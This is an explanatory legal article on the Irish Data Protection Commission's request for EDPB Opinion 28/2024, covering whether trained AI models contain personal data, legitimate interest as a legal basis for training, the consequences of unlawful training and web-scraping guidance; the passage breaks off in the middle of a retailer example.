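# The Irish Data Protection Commission's request for EDPB Opinion 28/2024 on AI models and personal data

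## Why Ireland's regulator asked for an opinion, and what it asked

*Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), from the European Data Protection Board (EDPB, or "the Board"), advises regulators on how EU data protection law applies to AI models trained on personal data. The Board is the body in which Europe's national data protection regulators agree on how to apply that law. Ireland's regulator, the Data Protection Commission (DPC), asked for the opinion on 4 September 2024, and the Board adopted it on 17 December. The DPC wanted to know whether a trained model still contains personal data, whether a company can train or run one without people's consent, and what happens to a model whose training broke the law. The first question matters because, if a model contains personal data, people's rights and regulators' powers extend to the model itself as well as to the dataset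 used to train it.

Under the European Union's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable living person, the "data subject". This includes names, online identifiers and sets of details that together single someone out. "Processing" is almost anything done with such data, from collecting it to erasing it. The organisation that decides why and how to process the data is the "controller". It must be able to show that it complied with the law, and it needs one of the six legal bases in Article 6, of which consent is the best known. The one at issue in the opinion is legitimate interest, which needs no consent but fails where the data subject's interests or rights outweigh the controller's.

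Each country has its own regulator, or supervisory authority. A company that works across borders deals mainly with the regulator in the country where it has its main EU establishment, known as its lead supervisory authority. For Meta and X, that country is Ireland. In a statement by the Data Protection Commission (2024) the day after the Board adopted the opinion, the DPC's chair, Des Hogan, described the regulator as lead authority for "many of the world's largest tech companies". A complaint from Vienna about training on social media posts therefore tends to go to the DPC in Dublin. Other regulators can object to how the DPC proposes to handle the complaint, so it has reason to consider their views before it decides.

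### Complaints, disagreement and a court case

The Data Protection Commission's (DPC's) *Request for an Opinion of the European Data Protection Board* lists complaints first among its reasons. Some came from people in Ireland, and regulators elsewhere referred others. The Austrian privacy group noyb's case file, *C081-06 Meta Platforms Ireland Limited*, records one such referral. noyb complained to the Austrian regulator on 6 June 2024 about Meta's plan to train AI on its users' data, and the regulator forwarded the complaint to the DPC on 30 August, five days before the DPC wrote to the Board. Meta had already paused the plan at the DPC's request, as The Irish Times' *Meta pauses AI plans for Europe after Irish regulator request* (2024) reported.

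The DPC also wrote that individual regulators had already considered some of the key questions and reached different views. It did not name the regulators or describe their positions. The Board had no common position on which legal basis could support training, or on whether a trained model continues to process personal data. The Board was planning guidelines on related subjects, including anonymisation and data scraping for generative AI, and the DPC argued that those drafts needed an agreed starting point. A common position would also let regulators decide the pending complaints consistently.

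The DPC's request arose from a dispute with X, formerly Twitter, which had been using Europeans' public posts to train its chatbot Grok. In early August 2024 the DPC went to the Irish High Court under section 134 of the Data Protection Act 2018, which lets it seek an order to suspend, restrict or prohibit processing when people's rights need urgent protection. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the DPC argued that X's safeguards fell short of the GDPR and that X had refused to stop the processing or delay the next version of Grok.

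On 8 August X undertook to suspend its use of the posts it had processed between 7 May and 1 August. The Data Protection Commission's *The DPC welcomes X’s agreement to suspend its processing of personal data* (2024) described the regulator's court application as the first such action by any lead authority. Ms Justice Reynolds, who heard the application, agreed that it was urgent. She remarked that X had not introduced its extra safeguards until months after the processing began, and even then had not given them to all users at once.

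The case ended on 4 September, when the Data Protection Commission (2024) announced that X would keep to its undertaking permanently and that the court had struck out the proceedings. Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Bows to EU Data Protection Demands on Grok AI Scraping* (2024) described the outcome as a commitment to delete the data, which goes further than the wording of the DPC's statement. The settlement left no ruling on whether X could lawfully train on public posts. The DPC had used an emergency power to stop one company but still lacked an agreed answer to the underlying legal question, and it announced its request to the Board in the same statement.

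The DPC's critics thought it should itself have questioned whether X's processing was legal. On 12 August noyb filed complaints against X with nine authorities to increase the pressure on the DPC, according to Reuters' *X hit with Austrian data use complaint over AI training* (2024). In a statement carried in Neowin's *NOYB hits X with nine GDPR complaints for bad AI training practices*, noyb's chair, Max Schrems, said he understood from the oral hearing that the DPC was questioning only X's safeguards and lack of cooperation, not the legality of the processing. The campaign group Privacy International took a harder line while the Board was drafting its opinion, arguing in *PI submission to EDPB on AI models* that developers had trained existing models without an adequate legal basis and that the models could not uphold people's GDPR rights.

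Schrems was criticising the court case, but a similar worry applies to the request, because a regulator that asks a general question can put off deciding a particular case. The Data Protection Commission (2025) opened a formal inquiry into the Grok training on 11 April 2025, eight months after it had gone to court and almost four months after the opinion. By then X had already given up the disputed posts. These dates are compatible with the worry, but they don't show that the request caused the wait.

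The DPC said it asked because these problems affected a whole industry and needed one European approach. Commissioner Dale Sunderland added that the opinion would help with complaints against "a range of different data controllers". A procedural argument for asking seems to me stronger. If the DPC had ruled on X alone, any regulator that disagreed could have objected, and the same dispute would have reached the Board anyway, tied to the facts of one company.

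### The four questions

In its request, the DPC defined an "AI model" as whatever results from training on a set of data, including a model that its developer means to train further. The DPC stressed that it was not asking the Board to adopt this definition for general use. The Board used the definition, limited the opinion to models trained on personal data, and distinguished the model from the AI system around it. For example, a customer service tool is a system that contains a model, which generates the replies.

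Put plainly, the DPC asked:

1. Does a finished model that a developer trained on personal data always fall outside the definition of personal data? If it does, at what stage does the personal data drop out? If it doesn't always, what makes the difference? And how can a controller prove its claim?
2. When a controller relies on legitimate interest to create or update a model, how should it show that this basis is appropriate? The DPC asked about first-party data, which the controller collected from the people concerned, and third-party data, which it got elsewhere, for example by web scraping.
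3. How should a controller show the same thing once training is over and the model is in use?
4. If a developer built a model with unlawfully processed personal data, does that affect the lawfulness of using the model afterwards? Does it matter whether the model still processes personal data?

The DPC's first question was easy to answer with a no because it included the phrase "in all cases", and a single model designed to give out facts about people in its training data is a counterexample. The follow-up question about proof is much harder because of two kinds of attack the DPC mentioned. Membership inference reveals whether a particular person's data was in the training set, and model inversion uses the model to reconstruct some of its training data. The DPC also asked whether erasing the original dataset makes any difference, and whether the "reduced format" in which a model keeps its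 training data is always, sometimes or never personal data.

The Irish regulator limited all four questions to the GDPR and the Law Enforcement Directive, the companion law for police and prosecutors. It expressly excluded the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI systems, and EU laws on digital markets, digital services and data governance. A controller that satisfies the Board on every point may still have duties under the excluded laws.

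### From request to publication

Article 64(2) of the GDPR lets any supervisory authority, the Board's chair or the European Commission ask for an opinion on a matter of general application, or one with effects in more than one member state. The DPC had never used this power before, according to the Irish law firm McCann FitzGerald in *All I want for Christmas is…an EDPB opinion*. The Board must answer unless it has already given an opinion on the same matter. It found that the DPC's request met both conditions because the questions were general and the models affected large numbers of people across Europe.

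The Board has eight weeks to adopt such an opinion, by simple majority, and can take six more if the subject is complex. Under its rules of procedure, the period starts when the chair and the requesting regulator agree that the file is complete, which they did on 13 September 2024. The chair used the extension, which moved the deadline from 8 November to 20 December. The Board held an event for stakeholders and consulted the EU AI Office, the Commission's unit for AI, before adopting the opinion on 17 December. It announced the result the next day in *EDPB opinion on AI models*.

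That is quick for a subject of this size, and I suspect the speed partly explains why the Board left so much to case-by-case assessment. The request itself was less visible than the opinion. After the opinion came out, Michael Veale asked the Board for the request's text under the EU's access-to-documents rules, in *Irish DPC Request on AI Models referred to in Opinion 28/2024*, and the Board granted him access.

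### How far the opinion binds anyone

The Board addressed the opinion to regulators and wrote that they should take "utmost account" of it in their investigations. That phrase comes from Article 64(7), but the legal duty there probably doesn't cover this kind of opinion. The opinion doesn't change companies' own duties under the GDPR.

The duty in Article 64(7) to take "utmost account" of the Board's opinion applies to a regulator that has sent the Board a specific draft decision, such as its approval of a multinational's rules for moving data abroad. The DPC had asked a general question under Article 64(2). In its order of 29 April 2025, *Ordonnance du Tribunal (dixième chambre)* (2025), the General Court of the European Union held that the duty does not extend to general opinions, rejecting the Board's argument that it does. Meta had asked the court to annul a different opinion, on platforms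 that make users choose between paying and accepting targeted advertising. But the Board issued that opinion under Article 64(2) too, so the court's reasoning also applies to the opinion the DPC requested. Meta lodged an appeal on 10 July 2025, according to LexisNexis' *Meta appeals to CJEU against General Court order* (2025).

A regulator still can't safely ignore the opinion. If it does not follow an opinion issued under Article 64 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 65(1)(c) allows any other regulator concerned, or the European Commission, to take the matter to the Board for a binding decision. The Board must adopt that decision by a two-thirds majority within a month, or two months if the matter is complex. If it misses the deadline, a simple majority is enough. Article 65(1)(a) provides a second route to the Board. If a lead authority's draft decision in a cross-border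 case departs from the opinion, other regulators can object, and any dispute they cannot settle goes to the Board.

The General Court held that, on either route, only the later decision is binding, and that a close look at the facts might lead the Board to revise its general view. The DPC had told Meta that its duty to cooperate with other regulators required it to take the advertising opinion into account. The judges accepted that regulators may have to consider non-binding acts, but did not accept that this makes the acts binding.

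In WhatsApp's case, a binding decision by the Board required the DPC to change the measures it had planned against the company, including the size of the fines, which came to €225 million. WhatsApp sued, and in February 2026 the Court of Justice of the European Union (2026) confirmed that a company in its position can challenge such a decision in court. If the General Court's order stands, nobody can bring an annulment action against Opinion 28/2024. A company would have to wait until a regulator or court applied the opinion to it and then contest that ruling. A national court could then ask the Court of Justice whether the opinion is valid.

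### Subjects the Board left aside

The Board listed five parts of the GDPR that it did not analyse, but warned that they may still matter for AI models. They include the impact assessment a controller must make before high-risk processing, and data protection by design, the duty to build safeguards in from the start. Another is Article 22, which covers automated decisions about people and concerns how a controller uses a model's output.

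Leaving out the compatibility of purposes more directly affects the companies whose plans had prompted complaints. Article 6(4) sets criteria for judging whether a controller may reuse data for a purpose other than the one it collected them for. A social network faces this question if it gathered posts to run its service and later wants to train a model on them.

The largest gap concerns special category data, such as information about health, religion or political opinions, which Article 9 forbids controllers from processing unless an exception applies. The Board only recalled two points from a 2023 judgment of the Court of Justice. First, if a controller collects sensitive and ordinary data together and cannot separate them when collecting them, the prohibition covers the whole set if even one sensitive item lacks an exception. Second, the exception for data that people have "manifestly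 made public" applies only if the person clearly intended to make the data available to everyone, and their presence on an open web page is not enough to show that. A large scrape of the web will almost certainly include information about someone's illness or religion, so its collector could pass the legitimate interest test and still breach Article 9.

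## Judging whether a trained model is anonymous, and what follows if its training was unlawful

The answer to the DPC's fourth question, about unlawful training, depends on the answer to its first, about whether a trained model is anonymous. If the model contains personal data, unlawful training can make its later use unlawful too. If it contains none, the GDPR does not cover running the model, and unlawful training does not make later use unlawful. A company accused of unlawful training therefore has good reason to claim that its model is anonymous.

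A model built to give out personal data about the people in its training set is not anonymous. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a speech model tuned on one person's recordings to mimic their voice. Most models have no such purpose, but the Board held that they too may have "absorbed" personal data in their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and that regulators must assess them case by case.

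### The two-part test

The Board considers a model anonymous only if the likelihood of directly extracting the personal data of people whose data was used to train it, and the likelihood of obtaining that data through queries, are both "insignificant". Direct extraction means getting the data out of the model itself, with little or no use of its query interface. Disclosure through queries counts whether the user was looking for the data or came across it by accident. Both likelihoods must be insignificant "for any data subject", so a model that is safe for nearly everyone can still fail.

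A regulator judges those likelihoods by considering the means that the developer or anyone else, including people who obtain the model without permission, is reasonably likely to use. Which means are reasonably likely depends on objective factors: the nature of the training data and the model, who can get access, what other information would help to identify someone, how much time and money it would take to get that information, and how the technology is developing.

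This makes the test harder to pass for a public model than for an internal one. An unknown number of people can attack a published model with methods its developer doesn't know about. Fewer people could plausibly attack a model that only employees can reach, and the Board accepted that a regulator may ask for less testing in that case. But the regulator should always consider direct access to the model, so a chatbot's developer can't assess only what appears in the chat window.

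### What a regulator examines

The Board listed evidence that a regulator may weigh, and stressed that no single item is decisive. The list starts with how the developer chose its sources and whether it left out unsuitable ones. It then covers minimisation, meaning whether the developer considered anonymous or pseudonymised data (data with codes in place of names) and whether it filtered out irrelevant personal data before training.

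Some training methods reduce overfitting, in which a model learns its examples so closely that it can repeat them. Differential privacy goes further by adding a measured amount of noise during training, so that the model comes out almost the same whether or not any one person's data was included. Output filters and similar measures can make a model less likely to disclose personal data when queried, but they may do nothing to stop someone from extracting the data directly from the model.

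The regulator then looks at audits and code reviews, which should show that engineers built the model as planned. It also looks at attack tests, including the membership inference and model inversion attacks that the DPC had mentioned and attempts to make the model repeat its training text. Passing these tests is evidence only that the model resists those attacks. The Board also wanted to see who ran the tests, when and with what results, along with the developer's risk assessments and the ratio of training data to parameters.

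The developer must prove that its model is anonymous. If a regulator can't confirm from the documents that the anonymisation measures worked, it can find that the developer breached its duty to demonstrate compliance, even if the regulator hasn't extracted anyone's data from the model.

### An invented example

To illustrate the anonymity test, suppose a company trains a language model on public forum posts and tests it with 10,000 prompts. Three of them make the model produce the same woman's name, home address and account of her illness, in the words of her own post.

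The 0.03% figure is an average over all the prompts, most of which had nothing to do with her. The company might call it insignificant, but if only three of the prompts concerned her, the model identified her every time. Clyde & Co's *Artificial Intelligence and Data Protection* (2025) pointed out that a raised likelihood of identification for one public figure could mean the entire model is not anonymous. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026), a draft for consultation, took the same position on datasets, stating that a technique can succeed even if it works against only one person.

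In one of the draft's examples, however, someone infers the salaries of a whole workforce but gets only one right with any confidence, and cannot tell whose it is. The EDPB did not count that as identification. So the woman's case would be different if the model produced thousands of plausible addresses and nobody could pick out the real one. But the model repeats her post word for word, which makes the result much easier to trust.

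The company could add a filter that blocks her name. If the filter works, queries no longer reveal her details, but the weights (the model's learned parameters) are unchanged, and anyone with a copy can run them without the filter. Whether the model now counts as anonymous depends on who could realistically get a copy.

The Board set no numerical threshold for "insignificant", and a single number would be hard to defend. The privacy consultant Ted, in *Answering the BfDI's questions on personal data in LLMs*, calculated that failing to protect 0.01% of the people in a web-scale dataset would put half a million of them at risk. Even if 10,000 randomly chosen prompts revealed no personal data, a developer could say with 95% confidence only that the true rate was below about 0.03%, and only for prompts of that kind. The lack of a threshold is therefore defensible, but developers may fairly complain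 that it leaves them unable to know before release whether they have done enough.

### Hamburg's argument that language models store no personal data

Two months before the DPC wrote to the Board, Hamburg's data protection regulator (HmbBfDI) had rejected the premise that a trained model can contain personal data. Its paper *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) began with how a large language model (LLM) handles text. Software splits the text into tokens, short fragments that each have a number. The name "Mia Müller" becomes "M", "ia", "Mü" and "ller", and the model keeps only learned relationships between such fragments, such as how likely "ller" is to follow "Mü" in a given context.

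In the cases where the Court of Justice had found information to be personal data, such as IP addresses, exam answers and vehicle identification numbers, the information pointed to a particular person or to something of theirs. HmbBfDI argued that token relationships don't do this, so they don't "relate" to anyone, however capable the attacker. It also doubted that extraction attacks prove much, because a model can produce true text by chance, checking the output requires training data that developers rarely publish, and an attack may take disproportionate effort or be illegal. It concluded that people's rights apply to a system's inputs and outputs, not to the model itself, and that unlawful training does not affect a company that later deploys the model.

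According to HmbBfDI, Denmark's regulator had taken a similar view of AI models in 2023. Baden-Württemberg's regulator disagreed. A&O Shearman's *Baden-Wuerttemberg DPA updates guidance on processing personal data in relation to AI* reports that the regulator wrote in October 2024 that numbers used to encode data can identify a person. The law firm VISCHER (2024) had proposed a middle position, in which the prompt is the means of identification, so the answer depends on which prompts people are likely to use in each application.

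The Board rejected the main step in Hamburg's argument because information can relate to a person even when its encoding hides the connection, and software may still recover it. Hamburg had anticipated a comparison with encryption and replied that no key restores the whole training set from a model. That is true but irrelevant, because the woman in the example needs protection against the recovery of her post, even if the rest of the forum is lost. Hamburg's point about checking outputs is better, and the Board's salary example gives it some support.

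The argument that extracting training data is too expensive has become less convincing. In *Scalable Extraction of Training Data from (Production) Language Models* (2023), Nasr and colleagues recovered training data for about $200. HmbBfDI objected that this figure covered only the queries and left out the expertise, staff time and comparison with nine terabytes of text. By July 2026, the EDPB considered that time and cost would not generally rule out the known extraction techniques, and it expected AI agents to make them cheaper.

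The illegality of extracting personal data from a model is also weaker evidence than it was that the model is anonymous. The EDPB draft presumes that people obey the law, but evidence that they break a particular ban can rebut that presumption. A contractual ban doesn't count as a legal prohibition, so a developer can't make its model anonymous by forbidding extraction in the terms of use.

Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, later wrote in its annual report, *Tätigkeitsbericht Datenschutz 2025* (2026), that the opinion, which it had helped to draft, replaces its own 2024 theses.

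### How much models memorise

Germany's federal regulator, the BfDI (2025), stated in July 2025 that language models can reproduce personal information from their training data verbatim. It then asked companies, researchers and others how large the problem is. Bortnikov and Gosten (2026), in *Personenbezug in großen Sprachmodellen*, reported the BfDI's findings from 30 responses, more than half of them from business. Of the answers, 37% rated the risk of extraction as real or high and 27% rated it as low, in some cases because the respondents expected only public figures' data to be extractable. Another 16% relied on safeguards to reduce the risk, 11% thought it varied from case to case, and 9% denied that extracted text is personal data.

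These are opinions rather than measurements. Bortnikov and Gosten, who work at the BfDI, noted that much of the research available at the time dealt with memorisation in general rather than memorisation of personal data. Neither a developer nor a critic can therefore settle the legal question by quoting a general memorisation rate. Ted concluded from the audits and papers he had reviewed that attacks keep improving, so a test can establish only the minimum that a model has memorised. Even many failed extraction attempts can't prove that a model is anonymous, though a single successful one can refute the claim.

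Respondents also disagreed about whether LLMs are anonymous. One sixth said they always are, which Bortnikov and Gosten noted is incompatible with the opinion, one sixth said they never are, and two thirds wanted a risk-based assessment. Ted was sceptical that LLMs can be anonymous, arguing that nobody can define personal data precisely enough for software to remove it from a scrape of the whole web, and that models seem to need some verbatim memorisation to write plausible language. He thought differential privacy was realistic when a company tunes a finished model on a smaller dataset that it understands. This protects the people in that dataset but not those in the original scrape.

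The sceptics have the stronger argument about models trained on most of the web. Such a model could be anonymous under the opinion, but the required evidence would be very hard to produce. A small model trained on well-structured data has a much better chance of qualifying.

### Anonymous for whom?

On 4 September 2025, a year after the DPC's request, the Court of Justice decided *EDPS v SRB*, a case that arose from the failure of a Spanish bank. The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, had collected comments from the bank's former shareholders and creditors and passed some to the consultancy Deloitte in pseudonymised form. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), who oversees data protection in EU institutions, found that the SRB should have told those people that Deloitte would receive their data.

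According to the CJEU's *The Court of Justice clarifies the scope of the concept of personal data* (2025), the Court held that pseudonymised data is not always personal data for everyone. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people concerned, the data may not be personal for that recipient. But the SRB's duty to inform people arose when it collected their comments, so the duty depended on whether the SRB could identify them, regardless of whether Deloitte, the recipient, could.

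Applied to AI, the ruling means that the same model could be personal data for its developer and anonymous for a hospital that runs a locked-down copy. As Sidley's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026) explained, anonymity depends on who holds the data and what they can realistically do with it. This is little help to the developer of a public model, because publishing the weights makes them available to everyone. Under the EDPB draft, if a holder is reasonably likely to pass data to someone who can identify people, the data is personal for the holder too. Outsourcing doesn't help a company either, because data that a contractor processes on a controller's behalf is assessed from the controller's perspective.

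The Board was already planning this anonymisation guidance when the DPC made its request. It adopted the draft on 7 July 2026 and consulted on it until 30 October, according to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* (2026). The final version is to replace the 2014 guidance that the Board told regulators to use in its opinion.

Under the EDPB's three proposed criteria, data is anonymous if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data about them, or draw a specific and meaningful inference about them. Data that fails any of the criteria needs closer analysis. The inference criterion matters most for AI models because a user can prompt a model with what they already know about someone to learn more.

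To check whether an inference comes from a person's own data, the draft suggests comparing two supposedly anonymous results. The same process, A, produces one from the original dataset, D, and the other from D′, which is D without that person's data. If the inference works equally well from A(D) and A(D′), it comes from general patterns and doesn't threaten anonymity. If it works only from A(D), it depends on that person's data. In the invented example, the company would train a second model without the woman's posts and see whether it could still produce her address. Training a second large model takes a lot of computation, but differential privacy keeps the two results close by design, for everyone in the dataset at once.

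### If the training broke the law

Suppose the company in the example had no legal basis for training on the forum posts. The Board addressed only this kind of breach, not others such as failing to inform people. It considered three scenarios.

If the company runs the model itself and the model still contains the woman's data, the regulator decides case by case how far the breach affects the lawfulness of that use. If the company relies on legitimate interest to run the model, the unlawful training counts in the balancing test. An order to delete the data would also stop the company from processing it further.

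If the company supplies the same model to a travel firm for customer service, the regulator examines each business separately. The travel firm is responsible for its own processing and should have made an appropriate check that the model was not trained unlawfully.

If the company makes the model anonymous before anyone deploys it, for example by retraining it so that nobody can obtain the woman's details from it, the GDPR does not apply to the model's operation. The travel firm's customers still have GDPR rights over the messages they type in, but the original breach does not make the handling of those messages unlawful. A name filter alone would not make the model anonymous if outsiders could obtain the weights.

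In each scenario the regulator can still act against the training. It can fine the company, temporarily restrict the processing or order the company to erase the unlawfully processed part of the dataset. Where partial erasure is impossible, it can order the company to erase the whole dataset, the model or both. The measure must be proportionate, given the risk to people, the gravity of the breach, the amount of data and what is technically and financially feasible. The Board said that regulators may take retraining into account as a remedy, and that national law may add to these rules. Italy's data protection code, for example, forbids the use of data processed in breach of data protection law.

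A precise remedy is hardly feasible. Respondents to the BfDI told Bortnikov and Gosten that developers can rarely find where a model encodes someone's data or reliably delete it. About three quarters of the answers favoured measures around the model, such as output filters, and some respondents called retraining too resource-intensive. A regulator may therefore have to choose between a filter that leaves the data in place and an order that costs the developer a great deal. Deleting the model would be hard to justify if only one woman's post was used unlawfully, but the case for it is much stronger if every post in the training set was.

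One objection to the third scenario is that it rewards a company that trains unlawfully, anonymises the model and keeps a valuable product. The regulator does keep its powers over the training, and a mere claim of anonymity is not enough. The EDPB draft adds that anonymising is itself processing and needs a legal basis, normally presumed to be the same as for the earlier processing. A company that had no basis for training will therefore struggle to find one for anonymising. Anonymity can also lapse as attacks improve, and the GDPR then applies again. Still, a company that passes the test gains overall if it pays a fine smaller than the model's value, and only a regulator willing to order erasure or a large fine can prevent that.

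### What a deploying company has to check

The travel firm should check where the training data came from, including whether it came from a data breach, and whether a regulator or court has found the training unlawful. The Board expected a more thorough check when using the model creates greater risks for the people in the training data. For high-risk systems, the AI Act requires the provider to declare compliance with EU data protection law. A regulator may take that declaration into account, but it isn't conclusive.

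Hamburg's regulator, HmbBfDI, considers this duty nearly impossible to meet for large language models. It wrote that proof is hardly achievable in practice because the training data usually comes from freely available internet sources that nobody can fully document. Searching for official findings is easier but may turn up little. The DPC's case against X ended in 2024 without a ruling on whether the training was lawful, so a company checking Grok then would have found no infringement on record. The Board, however, asked only for an appropriate assessment, which is less than proof that every document in the training set was lawful.

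Hamburg's data protection authority (HmbBfDI) concentrates on safeguards in the system around the model. In October 2025 it finished assessing LLMoin, a text assistant for the city's public administration, against the opinion. It judged that filters and standing instructions to the model limited the risk of extraction sufficiently, given that only a restricted group of staff could use the system. It began introducing LLMoin in its own office the following month. This approach is workable but answers only part of the Board's question, because a filter reduces the harm a model can do without showing whether its training was lawful. The finding also relied on internal use, so it would not apply to a public chatbot.

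## Testing whether legitimate interest can justify training or using a model

Training data usually includes personal data, even if the finished model is anonymous, so a developer needs a legal basis for collecting the data and training on it. A company that runs a model containing personal data also needs a legal basis. The DPC's second and third questions asked how a controller can show that legitimate interest is a suitable basis. The European Data Protection Board told regulators how to check a controller's reasoning and left the result to the facts of each case, without approving or ruling out legitimate interest for AI in general.

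The GDPR does not rank its six legal bases. The final version of the EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026) states that legitimate interest is not a last resort, but that controllers shouldn't choose it just because it seems less constraining. To rely on it, a controller must have a legitimate interest, must need the personal data to pursue it, and must show that people's interests and rights do not override it. The controller should assess all three conditions and record its reasoning before it starts processing the data.

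### The interest and the need for personal data

An interest is the benefit that the controller or someone else stands to gain. It must be lawful, clearly and precisely articulated, and real and present rather than speculative. The European Data Protection Board gave three examples that may qualify: developing a chatbot to assist users, developing a system to detect fraud, and improving threat detection in an information system.

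Most developers should manage this step, but it is harder for a company that builds a general-purpose model and can't yet list its uses. The EDPB's draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), issued for consultation, recommend that such a company state its objective in developing the model, including whether it is commercial, public or scientific. Being precise helps later, because a vague interest can't be weighed properly against people's rights.

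The processing is necessary if it serves the purpose and no less intrusive means would serve it equally well. Processing personal data is not necessary if the developer could reach its goal with a model that involves none. Otherwise, the regulator asks whether the amount of personal data is proportionate. In its draft, the EDPB does not rule out very large training sets, but it expects developers to narrow their collection and consider synthetic data.

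The result of the test depends heavily on how well the alternative must work. If more data makes a model even slightly better, a developer can argue that no smaller dataset would do. The European Data Protection Board's wording, that the alternative must work "just as effectively", supports this argument. But in a footnote the Board also quoted Advocate General Poiares Maduro, an adviser to the Court of Justice, who thought it enough for the alternative to "perform adequately". Under his standard, a developer might have to accept a somewhat weaker model. The Board used "just as effectively" again in the final guidelines of November 2026.

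### Weighing people's rights against the interest

In the balancing test, the regulator considers how the processing could affect people, and how serious and likely those effects would be. Financial and location data weigh heavily because they reveal a lot about someone's private life. Scale also matters, as does whether the people are children or the company's own customers. The possible harms include identity theft, discrimination and defamation, and people may censor themselves if they feel that someone is collecting everything they post. Controls against misuse, such as limits on making deepfakes, make some harms less likely. Benefits to the people concerned, such as better access to healthcare, also count.

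The European Data Protection Board treated people's reasonable expectations as a key factor. It said a regulator may ask whether the data was public, whether the person gave it directly to the company, what privacy settings the website offered, and whether the person knows the data is online.

Mentioning a use of data in a privacy policy does not by itself make that use reasonably expected. Under the GDPR, reasonable expectations depend on what people could foresee when the controller collected their data. Someone who posted family photos in 2012 had little reason to foresee a language model, whatever the policy says now. Informing people is also a separate legal duty. If it were enough, a company could make any use of data reasonably expected by announcing it. Kelly and O'Shea reported, for example, that X had switched on data sharing by default and that complainants found its September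 2023 privacy policy insufficiently clear about AI training.

A direct relationship with users doesn't guarantee that a company can rely on legitimate interest. In a 2023 case about Meta, the Court of Justice accepted that improving a product can be a legitimate interest. But it doubted that this interest could override users' rights, because the processing was extensive and users could not reasonably expect it.

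For scraped data, the EDPB draft contrasts two content-sharing platforms. One is open to all, does not prohibit scraping and tells users that it may happen, so they can reasonably expect third parties to train AI on what they upload. The other blocks scrapers and states that it does not allow AI training on its users' data, so they cannot reasonably expect such training. The French regulator, the CNIL, had already applied similar reasoning outside AI training. BCLP's *Web scraping for AI training in France* reports that the CNIL sanctioned Kaspr for collecting contact details from LinkedIn members who had restricted who could see them.

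### Safeguards that count, and safeguards the law already requires

If people's rights seem to outweigh the interest, the controller can add mitigating measures to change the result. Measures the GDPR already requires do not count as mitigating measures. The table compares some of these requirements with the European Data Protection Board's examples of measures that can go further.

| Subject | Existing duty | Possible mitigating measure |
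|---|---|---|
| Objections | Under Article 21, people can object for reasons relating to their own situation. The controller must stop unless it shows compelling grounds that override their rights, or needs the data for legal claims. | An unconditional opt-out, open to everyone before the processing starts, with no reasons needed |
| Erasure | The controller must erase data on the grounds listed in Article 17. | Erasure on request even if none of those grounds applies |
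| Information | The controller must give the details listed in Articles 13 and 14. | More detail about datasets and how the developer chose them, or an email or media campaign |
| Names and contact details | The controller must leave out personal data it doesn't need. | Replacing names and email addresses with fake ones, if data minimisation doesn't already require it |

An opt-out helps only if people have time to use it, so the Board also suggested a reasonable delay between collecting a dataset and training on it. If someone objects under Article 21 after training, the company may be able to do little beyond blocking certain outputs, even if the objection is valid.

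Once a model is in use, the main technical safeguard is an output filter. A company can also let people report that a model has reproduced their data, and it can publish its balancing test.

The EDPB's view of which measures are legal duties and which are extra safeguards can change, as it has for robots.txt. This is a file in which a website's owner lists the pages that automated crawlers should leave alone. In 2024 the EDPB treated respect for robots.txt as a possible mitigating measure, provided that the necessity test didn't already require it. The 2026 draft places it under data minimisation, which is a legal duty, and leaves it off the list of mitigating measures. If the final version keeps this approach, respecting robots.txt will count as meeting a legal duty rather than as an extra safeguard.

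### Guidance on web scraping

The Board adopted its draft scraping guidelines on 7 July 2026. The consultation closed on 30 October, and the Board had not published a final version by early December. *Web scraping for generative AI is subject to the GDPR* (2026), published by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, predicted that any changes to the draft would be small.

The draft covers private organisations that scrape the web to train generative AI, pay someone else to do it, or reuse a scraped dataset. It doesn't cover a company's own data, or data brokers that sell scraped datasets but don't train models. The American campaign group EPIC objected in October 2026 that leaving out brokers means nobody applies the recommended checks when these datasets are first put together.

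Two of the EDPB's examples show how much safeguards matter. A company that collects public voice recordings to build a voice generator, and does nothing to protect the recordings or prevent misuse, cannot rely on legitimate interest. By contrast, the developer of a text model would generally pass the balancing test if it:

- uses only freely accessible content that people have clearly made public themselves;
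- leaves out copyrighted material whose owners have objected;
- limits memorisation and harmful outputs;
- makes it easier for people to exercise their rights;
- publishes its sources.

This is the closest the Board has come to describing a safe approach, but its scope is narrow. Much of the personal information on the web is about someone other than the person who posted it, so a developer that scrapes widely will struggle to meet the first condition.

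The draft also partly fills the gap the opinion left on special category data. In *GC and Others*, a 2019 case about search engines, the Court of Justice held that the ban on processing such data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". In practice, the operator has to act when someone asks it to remove a link. The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to a developer that unintentionally collects sensitive data while scraping. The developer must show that its activity is similar to a search engine's in relevant ways and that it could not reliably tell what it would collect. It must also filter sources beforehand, delete sensitive data as soon as it finds any, test the model against attacks and monitor its output.

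The comparison with search engines is strained because a developer can't remove something a model has learned as quickly as a search engine can remove a link. The Board would accept output filters for now, with machine unlearning to follow if it becomes reliable.

The French regulator, the CNIL, published recommendations on legitimate interest and scraping on 19 June 2025, a year before the Board acted. An English version of the scraping guidance, CNIL's *The legal basis of legitimate interest* (2026), followed in January. The CNIL does not consider scraping unlawful in itself, but warns that copyright, database rights or a site's terms may forbid it. It has also called for specific legislation.

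The French data protection authority's focus sheet adds to the opinion mainly by separating mandatory measures from additional ones more clearly. Digital Policy Alert's *French Data Protection Authority released focus sheet* lists the mandatory measures, which include setting collection criteria in advance, excluding sensitive or unnecessary data, respecting technical and legal opposition to scraping, and giving people a way to object. Pseudonymisation and steps to prevent the cross-referencing of identifiers are additional measures. Developers in France therefore had a usable checklist in 2025, and the Board's later treatment of robots.txt matches it.

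### A retailer's support assistant

Suppose a kitchen appliance retailer wants to train an assistant to answer customers' questions about faults. It has 200,000 of its own support chats and plans to add posts scraped from a public repair forum.

Its interest is the same for both datasets and closely resembles the Board's chatbot example, so both pass the first step.

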